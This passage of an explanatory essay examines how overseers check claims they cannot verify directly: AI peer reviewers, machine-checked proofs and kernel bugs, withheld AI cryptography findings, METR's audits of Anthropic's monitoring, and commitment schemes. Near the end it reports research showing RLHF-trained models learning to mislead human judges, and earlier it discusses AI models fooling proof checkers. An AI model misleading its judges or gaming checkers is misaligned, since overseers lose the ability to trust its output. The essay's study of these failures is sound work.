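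None of these tests measured how often AI reviewers object to something that is fine. Litvak's best system made 512 comments on the ten papers and caught 71 errors. Some of the other comments may have been correct, since the original papers had faults of their own, but nobody checked them.

*FactReview* (Yue, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer kind of AI reviewer that lists a paper's claims, compares them with earlier research and runs the paper's code to check whether it produces the reported results. In a study of 36 papers, reviewers who used the system found 9.4 problems per paper, compared with 5.6 without it, and took 74% less time. Rerunning the code partly fills the biggest gap in ordinary peer review, but only for computational results. The system cannot repeat an experiment on mice or find out whether someone invented the data.

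### What a second opinion is worth

Editors ask for several reviews because one reviewer may notice what another misses. Let p be the chance that the first reviewer finds a flaw, and q the chance that the second finds it if the first has missed it. The chance that at least one of them finds it is

p + (1 − p) × q.

Suppose two reviewers each find 60% of a paper's flaws, and q is the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second catches. If their misses are independent, q is also 0.6 and together they find 84%. If they miss mostly the same flaws, so that q is only 0.1, they find 64%, and the second review adds only four percentage points. Their agreement that a paper is sound is then also weaker evidence, for the reason Goldman gives about followers who repeat a guru.

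Kim and colleagues measured this overlap by pairing each criticism from one reviewer with each criticism of the same paper from another. When both reviewers were human, 3% of the pairs made the same point about the same part of the paper. When both were AI models, 21% did. Some of that difference arises because shorter reviews produce a higher percentage of matching pairs, even if reviewers share the same fraction of their points. Two reviewers who make eight points each and share two match on 2 of 64 pairs (3%), while two who make four points each and share one match on 1 of 16 (6%). The AI reviews were about half as long as the human ones, which would explain a twofold difference, but the actual difference was about sixfold.

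An AI model and a human overlapped on 5% of pairs, only slightly more than two humans did. About a quarter of the AI models' criticisms matched nothing that any human had raised, and 82% of these were correct, so adding one AI reviewer to a human panel brings in a useful new perspective. Replacing the whole panel would lose many of the humans' criticisms, because the three AI models together made only 46% of them, even though they criticized 83% of the same parts of the papers.

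Litvak's results look more favorable to combining AI reviewers. His best system found 71 of the 100 errors, and all the systems together found 93. Running the same model three times found no additional errors, so the gain came from using different models. The two studies are compatible, because models limited to five criticisms will tend to pick the same obvious problems, while models that can make dozens of comments can raise different ones.

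Litvak's systems still tended to miss the same errors. If their misses had been independent, all 11 would have missed a given error less than once in 6,000 times, but they all missed seven of the 100. In all seven cases, Litvak had removed information from the paper instead of inserting a mistake. For example, he deleted one paper's statements about preregistration (publishing a study's plan in advance) and about having reported every measurement, and no system commented on their absence. Combining the systems also makes more work for an editor, who would have to sort the real problems from the rest of the more than 3,600 comments they made on ten papers.

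### A filter before replication

The best defense of peer review is that journals need a quick, inexpensive filter. Replicating every experiment before publication would take years and cost far too much, and other laboratories cannot try to replicate work they have not read about. The NeurIPS results suggest that reviewers can filter papers, since two committees agreed on most of the papers they rejected. Greenhalgh adds that the BMJ's tests treated reviewing as a search for errors, when its main purpose is interpretation and judgment. She may be right about the purpose, but reviewers disagree most on matters of judgment.

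A low threshold makes sense as long as a wrong acceptance does little harm, which depends on readers treating a published paper as a claim worth testing. Many readers expect more of publication. Smith describes a Financial Times news editor who, before running a front-page story about a paper, wanted to know whether it had been peer reviewed. The harm from a wrong acceptance grows when investors, courts or doctors rely on publication in the same way. A label showing how thoroughly each claim had been checked would help, and Nature's note on the Microsoft paper was a step in that direction.

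Critics make the harsher charge that peer review mainly certifies good presentation. Smith describes a study in which two researchers took 12 published psychology papers by authors at prestigious institutions, replaced the authors and institutions with invented ones, and resubmitted the papers to the journals that had published them. The journals recognized three and rejected eight of the other nine, citing poor quality. Ordinary inconsistency could account for part of this, since another committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted at NeurIPS. But eight rejections out of nine suggest that the original authors' reputations had helped.

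AI reviewers ignore reputation if they aren't given the authors' names, but they could still reward presentation. In *Stop Treating Metascientific Heuristics as Quality Filters in AI Review*, Hullman (2026) separates basic integrity checks from judgments of scientific worth. She thinks AI is well suited to the basic checks, such as looking for plagiarism, false citations and missing materials. She objects to ranking papers by visible signs of rigor, such as preregistration or results that hold up under many analyses. These signs do not reliably indicate good science, and authors who know that a reviewer rewards them will put their effort into producing them.

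The growing number of submissions makes this more pressing. AAAI-26 received more than 30,000, about twice as many as the year before. Hullman describes a possible spiral in which overloaded reviewers become less consistent, which encourages authors to submit weak papers, which overloads reviewers further. AI reviewers can handle the volume, but authors can use them too. Kim and colleagues have released a free service that reviews manuscripts before submission. Authors can use such a service to fix a wrong analysis, or to find out which sentences to rewrite when they have no good evidence.

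## Mathematical proofs that referees could not certify

Referees can in principle check every step of a mathematical proof, but some proofs are too long or difficult for them. Mathematicians increasingly have computers check such proofs.

### Twelve referees and a pile of oranges

In 1611 Johannes Kepler asserted that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. The balls in that pyramid fill π/√18 of the space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and his student Sam Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. They had reduced the infinitely many possible arrangements to about 5,000 candidates and used computers to rule out each one. The written part was 250 pages long, and the programs and their data took up three gigabytes.

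The *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the field's leading journals, assigned the proof to twelve referees, who held seminars on it for whole academic years. Reading every line of code was impossible, so they tested the results for consistency and studied the reasoning behind the programs. In 2002 their leader, Gábor Fejes Tóth, reported that they were 99% certain the proof was correct. One of the journal's editors told Hales that the referees could not get any further because they had "run out of energy".

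Under the threshold formula, an overseer who is 99% certain of a claim should accept it unless accepting it if false would do more than 99 times as much damage as rejecting it if true. Mathematicians have some reason to be that strict, because they build on one another's theorems. If an argument relies on 100 published results and each has an independent 99% chance of being right, the chance that all 100 are right is 37%.

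The journal decided to publish anyway. The full proof did not appear until 2006, and Hales, Adams and colleagues (2015) acknowledge in *A formal proof of the Kepler conjecture* that it was published without complete certification from the referees. The editors also issued a policy on computer-assisted proofs, under which they might not check the computer part line by line but would examine what the authors had done to prevent errors.

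Hales had already started looking for a way to check the proof without relying on referees. In January 2003 he announced Flyspeck, a project to write a formal proof, meaning one that a computer program can check step by step. Hales (2024), in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture*, estimates that the project took 20 work-years. The team finished in 2014 with about half a million lines of code, and one part of the final check took 5,000 hours of processor time.

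Flyspeck confirmed the theorem, so the referees' confidence in the conclusion was justified, but it did not confirm the proof they had read. Hales's team rewrote the argument around a different way of dividing up space and corrected hundreds of small errors as they went. The most significant error they found was in a central estimate of the original proof.

### A published proof without agreement

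Hales's referees believed his proof but ran out of energy before they could finish checking it. Specialists disagree about whether one crucial step in Shinichi Mochizuki's proof of the abc conjecture follows.

The conjecture concerns whole numbers that have no common factor and satisfy a + b = c. The product of the different primes that divide a, b or c is usually larger than c, but it can be smaller, as in 5 + 27 = 32, where it is 2 × 3 × 5 = 30. The conjecture is that the product is rarely much smaller than c, in the sense that for any exponent above 1, c exceeds the product raised to that exponent only finitely many times.

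Mochizuki, of Kyoto University, released his proof of the abc conjecture in 2012. It relies on inter-universal Teichmüller theory, a large theory he developed himself. In 2018 the German mathematicians Peter Scholze and Jakob Stix objected to the derivation of Corollary 3.12 in the third of his four papers. The proof depends on this corollary, which would imply the abc conjecture if true, as the mathematics wiki nLab explains. Mochizuki replied in *Comments on the Manuscript by Scholze-Stix Concerning Inter-Universal Teichmüller Theory (IUTCH)* (2018) that the two had raised vague doubts without proving anything. A journal run by his own institute published the papers in 2021.

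Publication did not end the dispute. A reader's comment under Woit's *Two Number Theory Items (and Woody Allen)* quotes Scholze as writing in 2020 that "there is just no way that anything like what Mochizuki does can work". Joshi (2024) thinks the proof was incomplete and offers his own completion. Kiran Kedlaya, a number theorist, believes the apparent inconsistency came from a miscommunication and regards the question as open.

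Kedlaya belongs to a team that has tried to settle the matter with Lean, the proof-checking software most popular among mathematicians. The team includes Yuichiro Hoshi, a colleague of Mochizuki's, and two mathematicians who had led the formalization of a difficult theorem of Scholze's. *For the LANA Project Announcement* (ZEN Mathematics Center, March 2026) reports that after a year and a half the team could not get past one point, and did not know whether they had found a gap or reached the limits of their own understanding. Hoshi said that many of them still saw an insurmountable wall between Theorem 3.11 and Corollary 3.12, the same step that Scholze and Stix had disputed.

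Mochizuki is also writing Lean code. He reported in *On the Formalization of IUT* (2026) that, as of April that year, his group was early in the first of five stages and its code was not yet ready for release. He considers the logic of the disputed step simple and values Lean mainly as a way to communicate it.

The team's failure to formalize the step does not prove it wrong. But if the step is as simple as Mochizuki maintains, a complete formal version would be the quickest way to convince his critics, and his group is best placed to write one.

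### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is software for writing and checking formal proofs. A person or an AI system enters definitions, a statement and a proof in a programming language. The software breaks the proof into elementary steps, and a small program called the kernel checks that each step obeys the rules of logic.

The proof that 2 + 2 = 4 is a simple example. The definitions make 1 the number after 0, 2 the number after 1, and so on. Addition has two rules: a + 0 = a, and a plus the number after b is the number after a + b. By the second rule, 2 + 2 is the number after 2 + 1, and 2 + 1 is the number after 2 + 0. By the first rule, 2 + 0 is 2, so 2 + 1 is 3 and 2 + 2 is 4. The kernel can check each replacement by applying the definitions and rules, with no concept of what numbers are.

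HOL Light, the proof assistant used for most of the Flyspeck proof, has ten rules of inference, three axioms and a kernel of a few hundred lines. As long as the kernel works, mistakes in the tools that search for proofs, or in the AI that writes them, cannot let a false theorem through. New proofs also don't have to start from the axioms. Lean's shared library, Mathlib, contains nearly 300,000 theorems that later proofs can cite, according to *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026).

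Someone who relies on a formal proof can therefore skip the argument, but she has to trust the kernel, the definitions and the statement.

The kernel can fail. In July 2026 Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, a well-known problem about repeatedly halving even numbers and replacing each odd number N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted it because of a bug in the kernel, and nanoda, a separately written checker, accepted it because of a different bug. In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) said he knew of no case where an independent checker had caught an error that a kernel had missed.

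Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, still thinks second checkers are worthwhile. In *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, de Moura (2026) points out that the false proof needed two unrelated bugs in two programs, and that nanoda's developers had already fixed theirs in a newer version. His team had a fix for the kernel an hour after receiving a clear report.

AI makes such bugs more worrying, since a model told to prove something might find it easier to fool the checker. In *Riemann con leche*, Breitner (2026) writes that he has not seen an AI agent try this without being asked. As a defense, Claude wrote a new checker, con-leche, under his supervision, along with a proof that it can never accept a contradiction if standard set theory is consistent. Lean's official kernel checked that proof, so the reasoning is slightly circular. *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels* (de Moura, 2026)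 explains that Breitner also had AI translate the checker into a second programming language, to guard against possible bugs in the compiler that turns con-leche into a running program.

### A correct proof of the wrong statement

Better kernels do not fix a badly written statement. Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, gives an example in his Xena blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Fermat's Last Theorem says that aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ has no solution in positive whole numbers when n is 3 or more. Buzzard's Lean version omits "positive". Lean counts 0 as a natural number, so this version is false, because 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

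This mistake would do little harm, since nobody could then prove the statement. A mistake that makes the statement too easy is more dangerous. Suppose the author writes "some n" instead of "every n":

*For all positive whole numbers a, b and c, there is some n ≥ 3 for which aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ.*

The proof takes two lines. If a³ + b³ ≠ c³, then n = 3 works. If a³ + b³ = c³, then c is larger than both a and b, so a⁴ + b⁴ < c × a³ + c × b³ = c⁴, and n = 4 works. Every checker would rightly accept this proof, but a file named "Fermat's Last Theorem" would then contain only the proof of a homework exercise.

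Definitions can hide the same fault. Sonny's *What "Lean-Verified" Means, and What It Does Not* presents seven tiny Lean files, most of which appear to prove that 2 + 2 = 5. Three of the seven pass every automatic check, and only someone who reads the definitions will notice the trick.

How much reading this takes varies enormously. Flyspeck's formal statement is that for every packing of balls of radius 1 there is a constant c such that, for every r ≥ 1, the number of ball centers within distance r of the origin is at most

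πr³/√18 + cr².

Dividing by r³ shows that this is Kepler's conjecture. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the number of balls divided by r³ is the share of the container's volume that they fill. (Balls that cross the container's edge make this slightly inexact, but the error vanishes as r grows.) That share is at most π/√18 + c/r, a bound that approaches about 74% as the container grows. A mathematician can confirm this argument in a few minutes.

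The formal statement of the classification of finite simple groups, a huge theorem that the company Axiom recently formalized with AI, is much harder to read because it depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions in an AI-written library. Buzzard had met nobody who claimed to have carefully checked the most intricate definitions. He considers the existence of the proof by far the best evidence that the statement is right. The proof is good evidence that no slip made the statement false, but weak evidence that no slip made it too easy to prove.

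A paper and its code can also prove different things. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of AI-written mathematics papers. Of the 290 results that came with Lean code, Buzzard counts about 38 where the code does not even state the paper's main theorem, and OpenAI never said that it did. One paper proves Lech's conjecture, a problem in algebra open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. A formal proof can also prove the right theorem by a different argument from the paper's, in which case the code supports the theorem but not the written argument. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) cites research by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen, who found this in OpenAI's result on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow.

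Papers with no Lean code were riskier. Three such papers in OpenAI's release have since been retracted because of a sign error.

### The Riemann hypothesis in 17 million lines

Formal proofs used to take too much work for most mathematicians. The formal proof of Kepler's conjecture took 20 work-years, but in September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had formalized a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. AI systems soon began producing formal proofs of theorems that nobody had proved before.

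On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. Maier (2026), in *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that new claimed proofs appear every year and almost all are wrong.

Alpöge released 17 million lines of Lean and no readable proof, because written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages. No panel of referees could have read them. The developers and users of Lean and Mathlib nevertheless certified the proof the next day, in the Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). They followed four questions that Buzzard had published eight days earlier:

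| Question | Answer for the Riemann proof |
|---|---|
| Does the formal statement say what mathematicians mean? | Experts in Lean and number theory had vetted the statement in Mathlib |
| Does the code compile? | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| Does it prove that statement and not a look-alike? | Two independent tools confirmed the match |
| Is the proof valid, or does it exploit a bug? | Lean's kernel and several other checkers accepted it |

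The statement was older than the proof, which helped greatly. *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (Loeffler and Stoll, 2025) had described a formal version of the hypothesis more than a year earlier. It fits on one line: if the zeta function is zero at s, and s is neither 1 nor one of the numbers −2, −4, −6 and so on, then the real part of s is 1/2. Alpöge had no say in the wording, so he could not have made the problem easier, even by accident.

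Andrew Sutherland of MIT ran many of the first checks. His *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that nanoda took 28 minutes on a large computer and con-leche just over three. Claude had helped find the proof, written con-leche, and helped Sutherland run the checks. This overlap would have been a serious problem if the overseers had been asking for Claude's opinion. But Chris Bailey wrote nanoda, other people repeated the checks on their own machines, and a program that follows fixed rules gives the same answer whoever runs it.

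The certificate establishes that the hypothesis is true, so mathematicians can use it in other proofs, but they cannot learn from the certificate why it is true. "I believe in a proof if I understand it," the geometer Pierre Deligne said of computer proofs in 2003, and by that standard the work of understanding this proof has hardly begun. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for the problem, had not yet recognized the proof as of November 25, according to Radar Digital's *Riemann hypothesis proof with Claude is certified in Lean* (2026).

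On the day of Alpöge's release, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page proof of a more general form of the hypothesis. Alessandro Masullo had written the proof without AI, and another mathematician had been reading it for months. Torres reports that within about eight hours, readers using AI models had told Vakil about problems in the proof.

### A shorter proof and a promised one

Claude's solution of the invariant subspace problem is only five pages long, so people could check it too. The problem asks whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. The paper, which Anthropic released on December 2, 2026, constructs an operator that does not. Antipov (2026) reports in *5 страниц против столетия исследований* that Anthropic's researchers read and confirmed the argument,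 and that a formal version passed the computer check.

The website Go Check Yourself (GCY) then rebuilt the formal proof from scratch. *GCY's audit of the claimed counterexample to the invariant subspace problem* (2026) found that three checkers accepted the proof. The auditors also traced every definition to make sure that the statement concerned Hilbert spaces. Mathematicians already had counterexamples in the broader class of Banach spaces, so with a loose definition the proof would have established a known result instead of resolving a famous open problem.

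On December 7 Alpöge announced that he and a colleague had proved the abc conjecture and several other famous conjectures with Claude. Raw Story's *'The world will never be the same'* (2026) reports that he released formal statements with "sorry", Lean's placeholder for a missing proof, in place of every proof. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto noted this but expected the proofs to follow shortly. Until they do, the main reason to believe the announcement is Alpöge's track record, which is excellent after the Riemann hypothesis. A proof would settle the abc conjecture but would not by itself show whether Mochizuki's argument works.

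Mathematicians have reason to announce results early, just as inventors have reason to file patents early, because both want to establish priority. In September the blog Computational Complexity (2026) observed that mathematicians were using Lean proofs as time-stamps, to claim a theorem before writing it up properly. A mathematician who releases only the statement of a theorem can claim it even sooner, but gives others no proof to check.

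Once the proof exists, a formal check works well even when most claims are false. In the earlier worked example, 2% of claims were true and the check passed one false claim in ten, so a claim that passed had only a 0.16 probability of being true. If the check passed one false claim in 10,000, that probability would be above 0.99. An overseer could then accept submissions from an AI system that was usually wrong, provided that someone other than the AI had decided what statement was to be proved.

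### Software, and claims that do not fit

The same method applies to computer programs, because a program's behavior follows from its code and the rules of its programming language. The proof checker con-leche is one example. Hales and colleagues mention two older projects of roughly Flyspeck's size: CompCert, which produced a formally verified C compiler, and seL4, which verified the core of an operating system.

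A proof covers only the property it states. Suppose someone proves that a software library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size. A larger input could still crash it, and the library could return wrong answers without any memory error. Before relying on the proof, a company has to compare the stated property with how it uses the library.

Formal proof works for claims whose truth follows from definitions and explicit assumptions, including mathematical theorems, the correctness of an algorithm, and the logic of a chip design. It cannot establish whether dapagliflozin lowers blood glucose or whether Microsoft's wires contain Majorana zero modes, because definitions do not determine what happens in a kidney or a wire.

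Part of an empirical claim can still be proved formally. A physicist could prove that a device with certain properties would protect quantum information, and the proof would list which properties someone has to measure. A drug company could prove that its software correctly calculated a trial's confidence interval from the data file, but the regulator would still need to find out whether the patients in that file existed.

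## AI findings announced with the evidence withheld

Alpöge had released the entire Riemann proof, so anyone with a large enough computer could check it. About two weeks later, Anthropic and OpenAI announced mathematical findings that outsiders cannot check. The companies withheld the evidence because it could help someone break the encryption that protects the internet.

### What the companies announced

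In a joint statement published on December 5, 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some widely used cryptography while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. The companies said that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public and did not affect the newer post-quantum standards, which the US standards agency NIST chose to withstand future quantum computers.

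The companies did not name the algorithms, describe their methods or give exact dates of discovery. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government first and consulted it on "what to disclose and when." They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models and began adding safeguards to stop their models from helping develop new attacks. Both had planned to move their own systems to the post-quantum standards several years from now, but now intend to finish in the first half of 2027 and to move critical systems earlier.

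The secrecy makes it harder for others to prepare, since a company with thousands of systems needs to know which to replace first. *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory* (Tsai, 2026) collects early reactions to the government's warning. Matthew Prince, who runs the internet company Cloudflare and said he had been briefed, told people to distrust both of the main families of public-key encryption now in use. Filippo Valsorda, a cryptography engineer working from the public notices, guessed that one of them might still work as a stopgap.

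### What the agencies confirmed

On December 2, three days before the companies' statement, the National Security Agency (NSA) urged operators of the most sensitive US networks to "immediately accelerate" the switch. It said the discoveries, alongside existing concerns about quantum computing, presented a "significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. But in a joint statement the same day, the NSA and two other federal bodies said there was no immediate and widespread threat. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026) reports that Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two.

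Both could be true. The NSA also warned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted information to decrypt later. A diplomatic message that nobody can read today could still do harm if someone reads it in five years.

Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) gave the plainest confirmation. *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on December 3 that the discovery was "new" and "valid" and concerned algorithms currently in use. He did not expect criminals to be able to exploit it. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office also agreed with the NSA's assessment.

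Whitehouse distinguished the discovery from research that Anthropic had published on November 30, which described a theoretical quantum attack on the post-quantum standards. The companies also say the withheld weaknesses are unrelated to that work. The distinction matters because everyone involved is telling the public to adopt those standards. Outside cryptographers can examine the published attack, but they have to take the companies' word that the secret findings do not affect the standards.

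### What an outsider can rely on

Two rivals, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported similar discoveries. OpenAI would ordinarily gain from exposing a false claim by Anthropic, so by Goldman's test for agreement among experts, its report supports Anthropic's claim to some degree. But both companies benefit if people believe their unreleased models can make such discoveries, and without the dates of the discoveries, nobody can check whether one prompted the other. The companies also did not say whether they had found the same weakness. If they found different ones, neither finding confirms the other, though together they suggest that current models can find weaknesses of this kind.

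Confirmation by the agencies is stronger evidence, because they have mathematicians who can check the work and would lose credibility by endorsing a mistake. However, Whitehouse said the NCSC had learned of the discovery from its US partner through classified channels, and he did not explain how the NCSC knew the discovery was valid. If the NCSC relied on the NSA's judgment, the British confirmation adds little to the American one. When asked who had made the discovery and why the details were secret, Whitehouse referred the questions to the NSA.

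*NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) notes that the NSA already wanted this switch and that its warning came a month before a January 1 deadline under its existing program. The agency therefore has a motive to stress the danger, but little reason to invent a discovery that two companies would then have to vouch for.

The companies' plans are another kind of evidence. Replacing a large company's encryption within months takes engineers away from other work, which a company would be less likely to accept for a claim it knew to be false. But quantum computers would have forced the same switch eventually, so acting on the claim added only the expense of hurrying. The companies have also only promised to meet the new schedule so far. The NCSC, by contrast, kept its existing timetable, which gives the highest-priority systems until the end of 2030, though Whitehouse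 insisted that its deadlines were not optional.

Anthropic also has a record in this field. Its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude*, published in July 2026, described an attack that significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature scheme, and a better attack on a reduced version of AES, a very widely used cipher. Neither attack affected any system in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green explained in *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) that the HAWK result was extremely easy to verify, because anyone given the code could see whether it recovered secret keys. The AES result was harder to verify, because even with a formal proof, experts would have to vet the statement being proved.

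This record makes it believable that Anthropic's models found something, but it is less informative about a claim whose evidence is withheld, because in July Anthropic knew that outsiders would look for mistakes. The record also does not show how serious the new weaknesses are.

The evidence that the weaknesses exist is strong, mainly because of the agencies, but there is little evidence of how severe they are. This is enough for many decisions. Suppose a bank would lose $1 million by hurrying the switch unnecessarily and $20 million by delaying it when the danger is real. By the threshold formula, the bank should hurry if it thinks the chance of real danger is above 1/21, or about 5%. But nothing the companies or agencies have released would justify shutting down its payment system tomorrow, which would cost far more.

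### An evaluator that can publish its doubts

Anthropic has also shown confidential evidence to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI systems. METR publishes its reasoning and the terms of its access, so readers can judge it better than they can judge an intelligence agency.

In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, there was little risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. Their best guess was that the risk was low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But examples that appeared only in the internal report led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring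 of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

An intermediary is most useful in cases like this, where the withheld evidence counts against the claimant. A reader of the public report could have noticed that something was missing, but could not have known that the missing evidence would make the monitoring look worse.

METR had much more access for its next assessment, which examined how fast Anthropic's research was speeding up. About two and a half full-time-equivalent staff worked at the company for 11 weeks and held about 15 interviews, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They saw internal data on unreleased models but did not try the models. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

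METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. METR could still disclose that there were redactions and which conclusions depended on the redacted evidence, and it listed the important evidence it could not discuss.

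The redactions matter because the public evidence supports a wide range of estimates. METR's main analysis of benchmark scores put the speedup at 1.9 times, but other reasonable choices gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it would not be surprised by a true figure near 1.3 or 3. Its choice of "about twice" therefore rests partly on evidence that readers cannot see. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) quotes METR's comment that readers must rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal." Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive details.

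METR's access exposed a difference between Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2." According to Brinsa, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 in its private report and said a higher figure was plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

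Critics doubt that METR is independent enough. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small and too close to the company, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. Gyges quotes METR acknowledging that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that the research center where it works also hosts some of those people. METR took no payment for the November assessment, but Anthropic provided free use of its models for the work.

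Gyges wrote before METR published either set of criticisms. Those criticisms show that METR will contradict Anthropic in public, but they do not address the point about authority. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限*, reports that since October 15, six METR staff have had nearly the same access as Anthropic's own risk team, and that Anthropic cannot veto the risk analysis they publish. But Anthropic granted this access voluntarily.

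Cotra (2026) notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that AI companies do not make standardized claims about risk that an auditor could cleanly confirm or refute, and that researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to escape human control. Better access would not solve these problems. METR therefore has to offer a judgment, which readers can evaluate only if they can see the evidence behind it. The NCSC had an easier task, because an algorithm either has the claimed weakness or does not.

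### Committing to a result without revealing it

A claimant can also give outsiders something to check without an intermediary. The simplest tool is a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of characters. SHA-256, a common hash function, produces 64 characters whether the file is one page or a thousand. Changing a single comma produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from the string or to construct another file that produces the same string.

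Anthropic could have used one as follows:

1. Write the findings in a file and add a long random number, so that nobody can guess the contents and test the guess.
2. Publish the file's hash.
3. Release the file once the danger has passed, so that anyone can recompute the hash and compare.

Scientists did something similar long before computers. In 1676 Robert Hooke published his law of springs as an anagram, and gave the solution two years later.

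A matching hash proves that the claimant had that exact file when it published the hash. This settles disputes over priority and prevents the claimant from improving the result afterward without being noticed. It does not show that the result is correct, because a false proof can be hashed too. A claimant can also publish hashes of many files and later reveal only the file that turned out well.

The hash function must also be sound. In 2007 the cryptographers Marc Stevens, Arjen Lenstra and Benne de Weger prepared 12 documents naming different winners of the next US presidential election, all with the same MD5 hash, and published that hash as a supposed commitment to a single prediction. They did it to show that people should stop using MD5, an older hash function with known weaknesses. A company announcing flaws in unnamed cryptography would have to assure readers that the flaws did not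 affect its hash function.

### Proving possession

A zero-knowledge proof goes further by convincing someone that a statement is true without revealing why. Shafi Goldwasser, whom Anthropic and OpenAI cite in their statement, introduced the idea with Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff in the 1980s.

In a standard illustration, you have a red ball and a green ball, and a color-blind friend suspects that the balls are identical. He holds one in each hand, puts them behind his back, swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. You tell him whether he swapped them. If the balls were identical, you could only guess, and your chance of being right 20 times in a row would be (1/2)²⁰, about one in a million. After 20 correct answers he can be confident that the balls differ, but he still does not know which is red.

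For an attack that runs quickly, a simple challenge would serve much the same purpose. An outsider could create new secret keys and ask the company to do something that should be impossible without them. Success would show that the company could break the scheme, without revealing how. If the weakness only reduces the theoretical effort of an attack, the company would have nothing to demonstrate, but it could write a formal proof and then prove in zero knowledge that a proof checker accepts it. In 2024 Evan Laufer, Alex Ozdemir and Dan Boneh published zkPi, a system that does this for some theorems in Lean.

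Santiago Cuéllar and colleagues also applied the method to security flaws, building Cheesecloth, a tool that can prove a program has a vulnerability without revealing the input that triggers it. They demonstrated it on known flaws in old versions of real software, including the Heartbleed bug in OpenSSL, which many websites had used to protect their traffic.

These methods hide the reasoning, but the person checking has to know what statement is being proved. A public proof that a particular algorithm is weak would tell attackers where to look, information that Anthropic and OpenAI chose to withhold. The companies could run the test privately for a government agency, but the public would then have to trust the agency. Even a public proof would not show that an AI had found the weakness, or that the company had disclosed the worst one it knew of.

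The companies' statement contains neither a hash nor a zero-knowledge proof. Publishing a hash would have taken almost no effort, given attackers no useful information, and let outsiders check later that the companies had not changed their account of what they found.

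## Human judges and AI systems trained to win their approval

Anthropic and OpenAI kept the evidence for their cryptographic findings from outsiders. Even an overseer who can see all the evidence may misjudge a claim if the claimant has learned what convinces her. AI systems can learn this from a common training method that rewards answers human judges approve of.

### What the reward measures

Developers can train AI systems to win human approval through reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People rate a model's answers, and developers use the ratings to train a second model, called a reward model, to predict how people would rate new answers. The developers then adjust the original model repeatedly so that its answers score higher with the reward model.

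Human raters can approve of answers that are false. Raters in a hurry overlook subtle errors and tend to favor answers that are assertive, long or flattering. Training strengthens whatever earns a high score, including features that make a wrong answer look right, even if the model doesn't intend to deceive anyone.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether ordinary training has this effect. They used two small models, one that answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and one that wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers judged the answers; they had three minutes for each and could consult the passage. Ten students with programming experience judged the programs; they had ten minutes for each and could run it. The judges were paid more for correct verdicts.

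| Task and source of the reward | Rise in overall approval | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar answers | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
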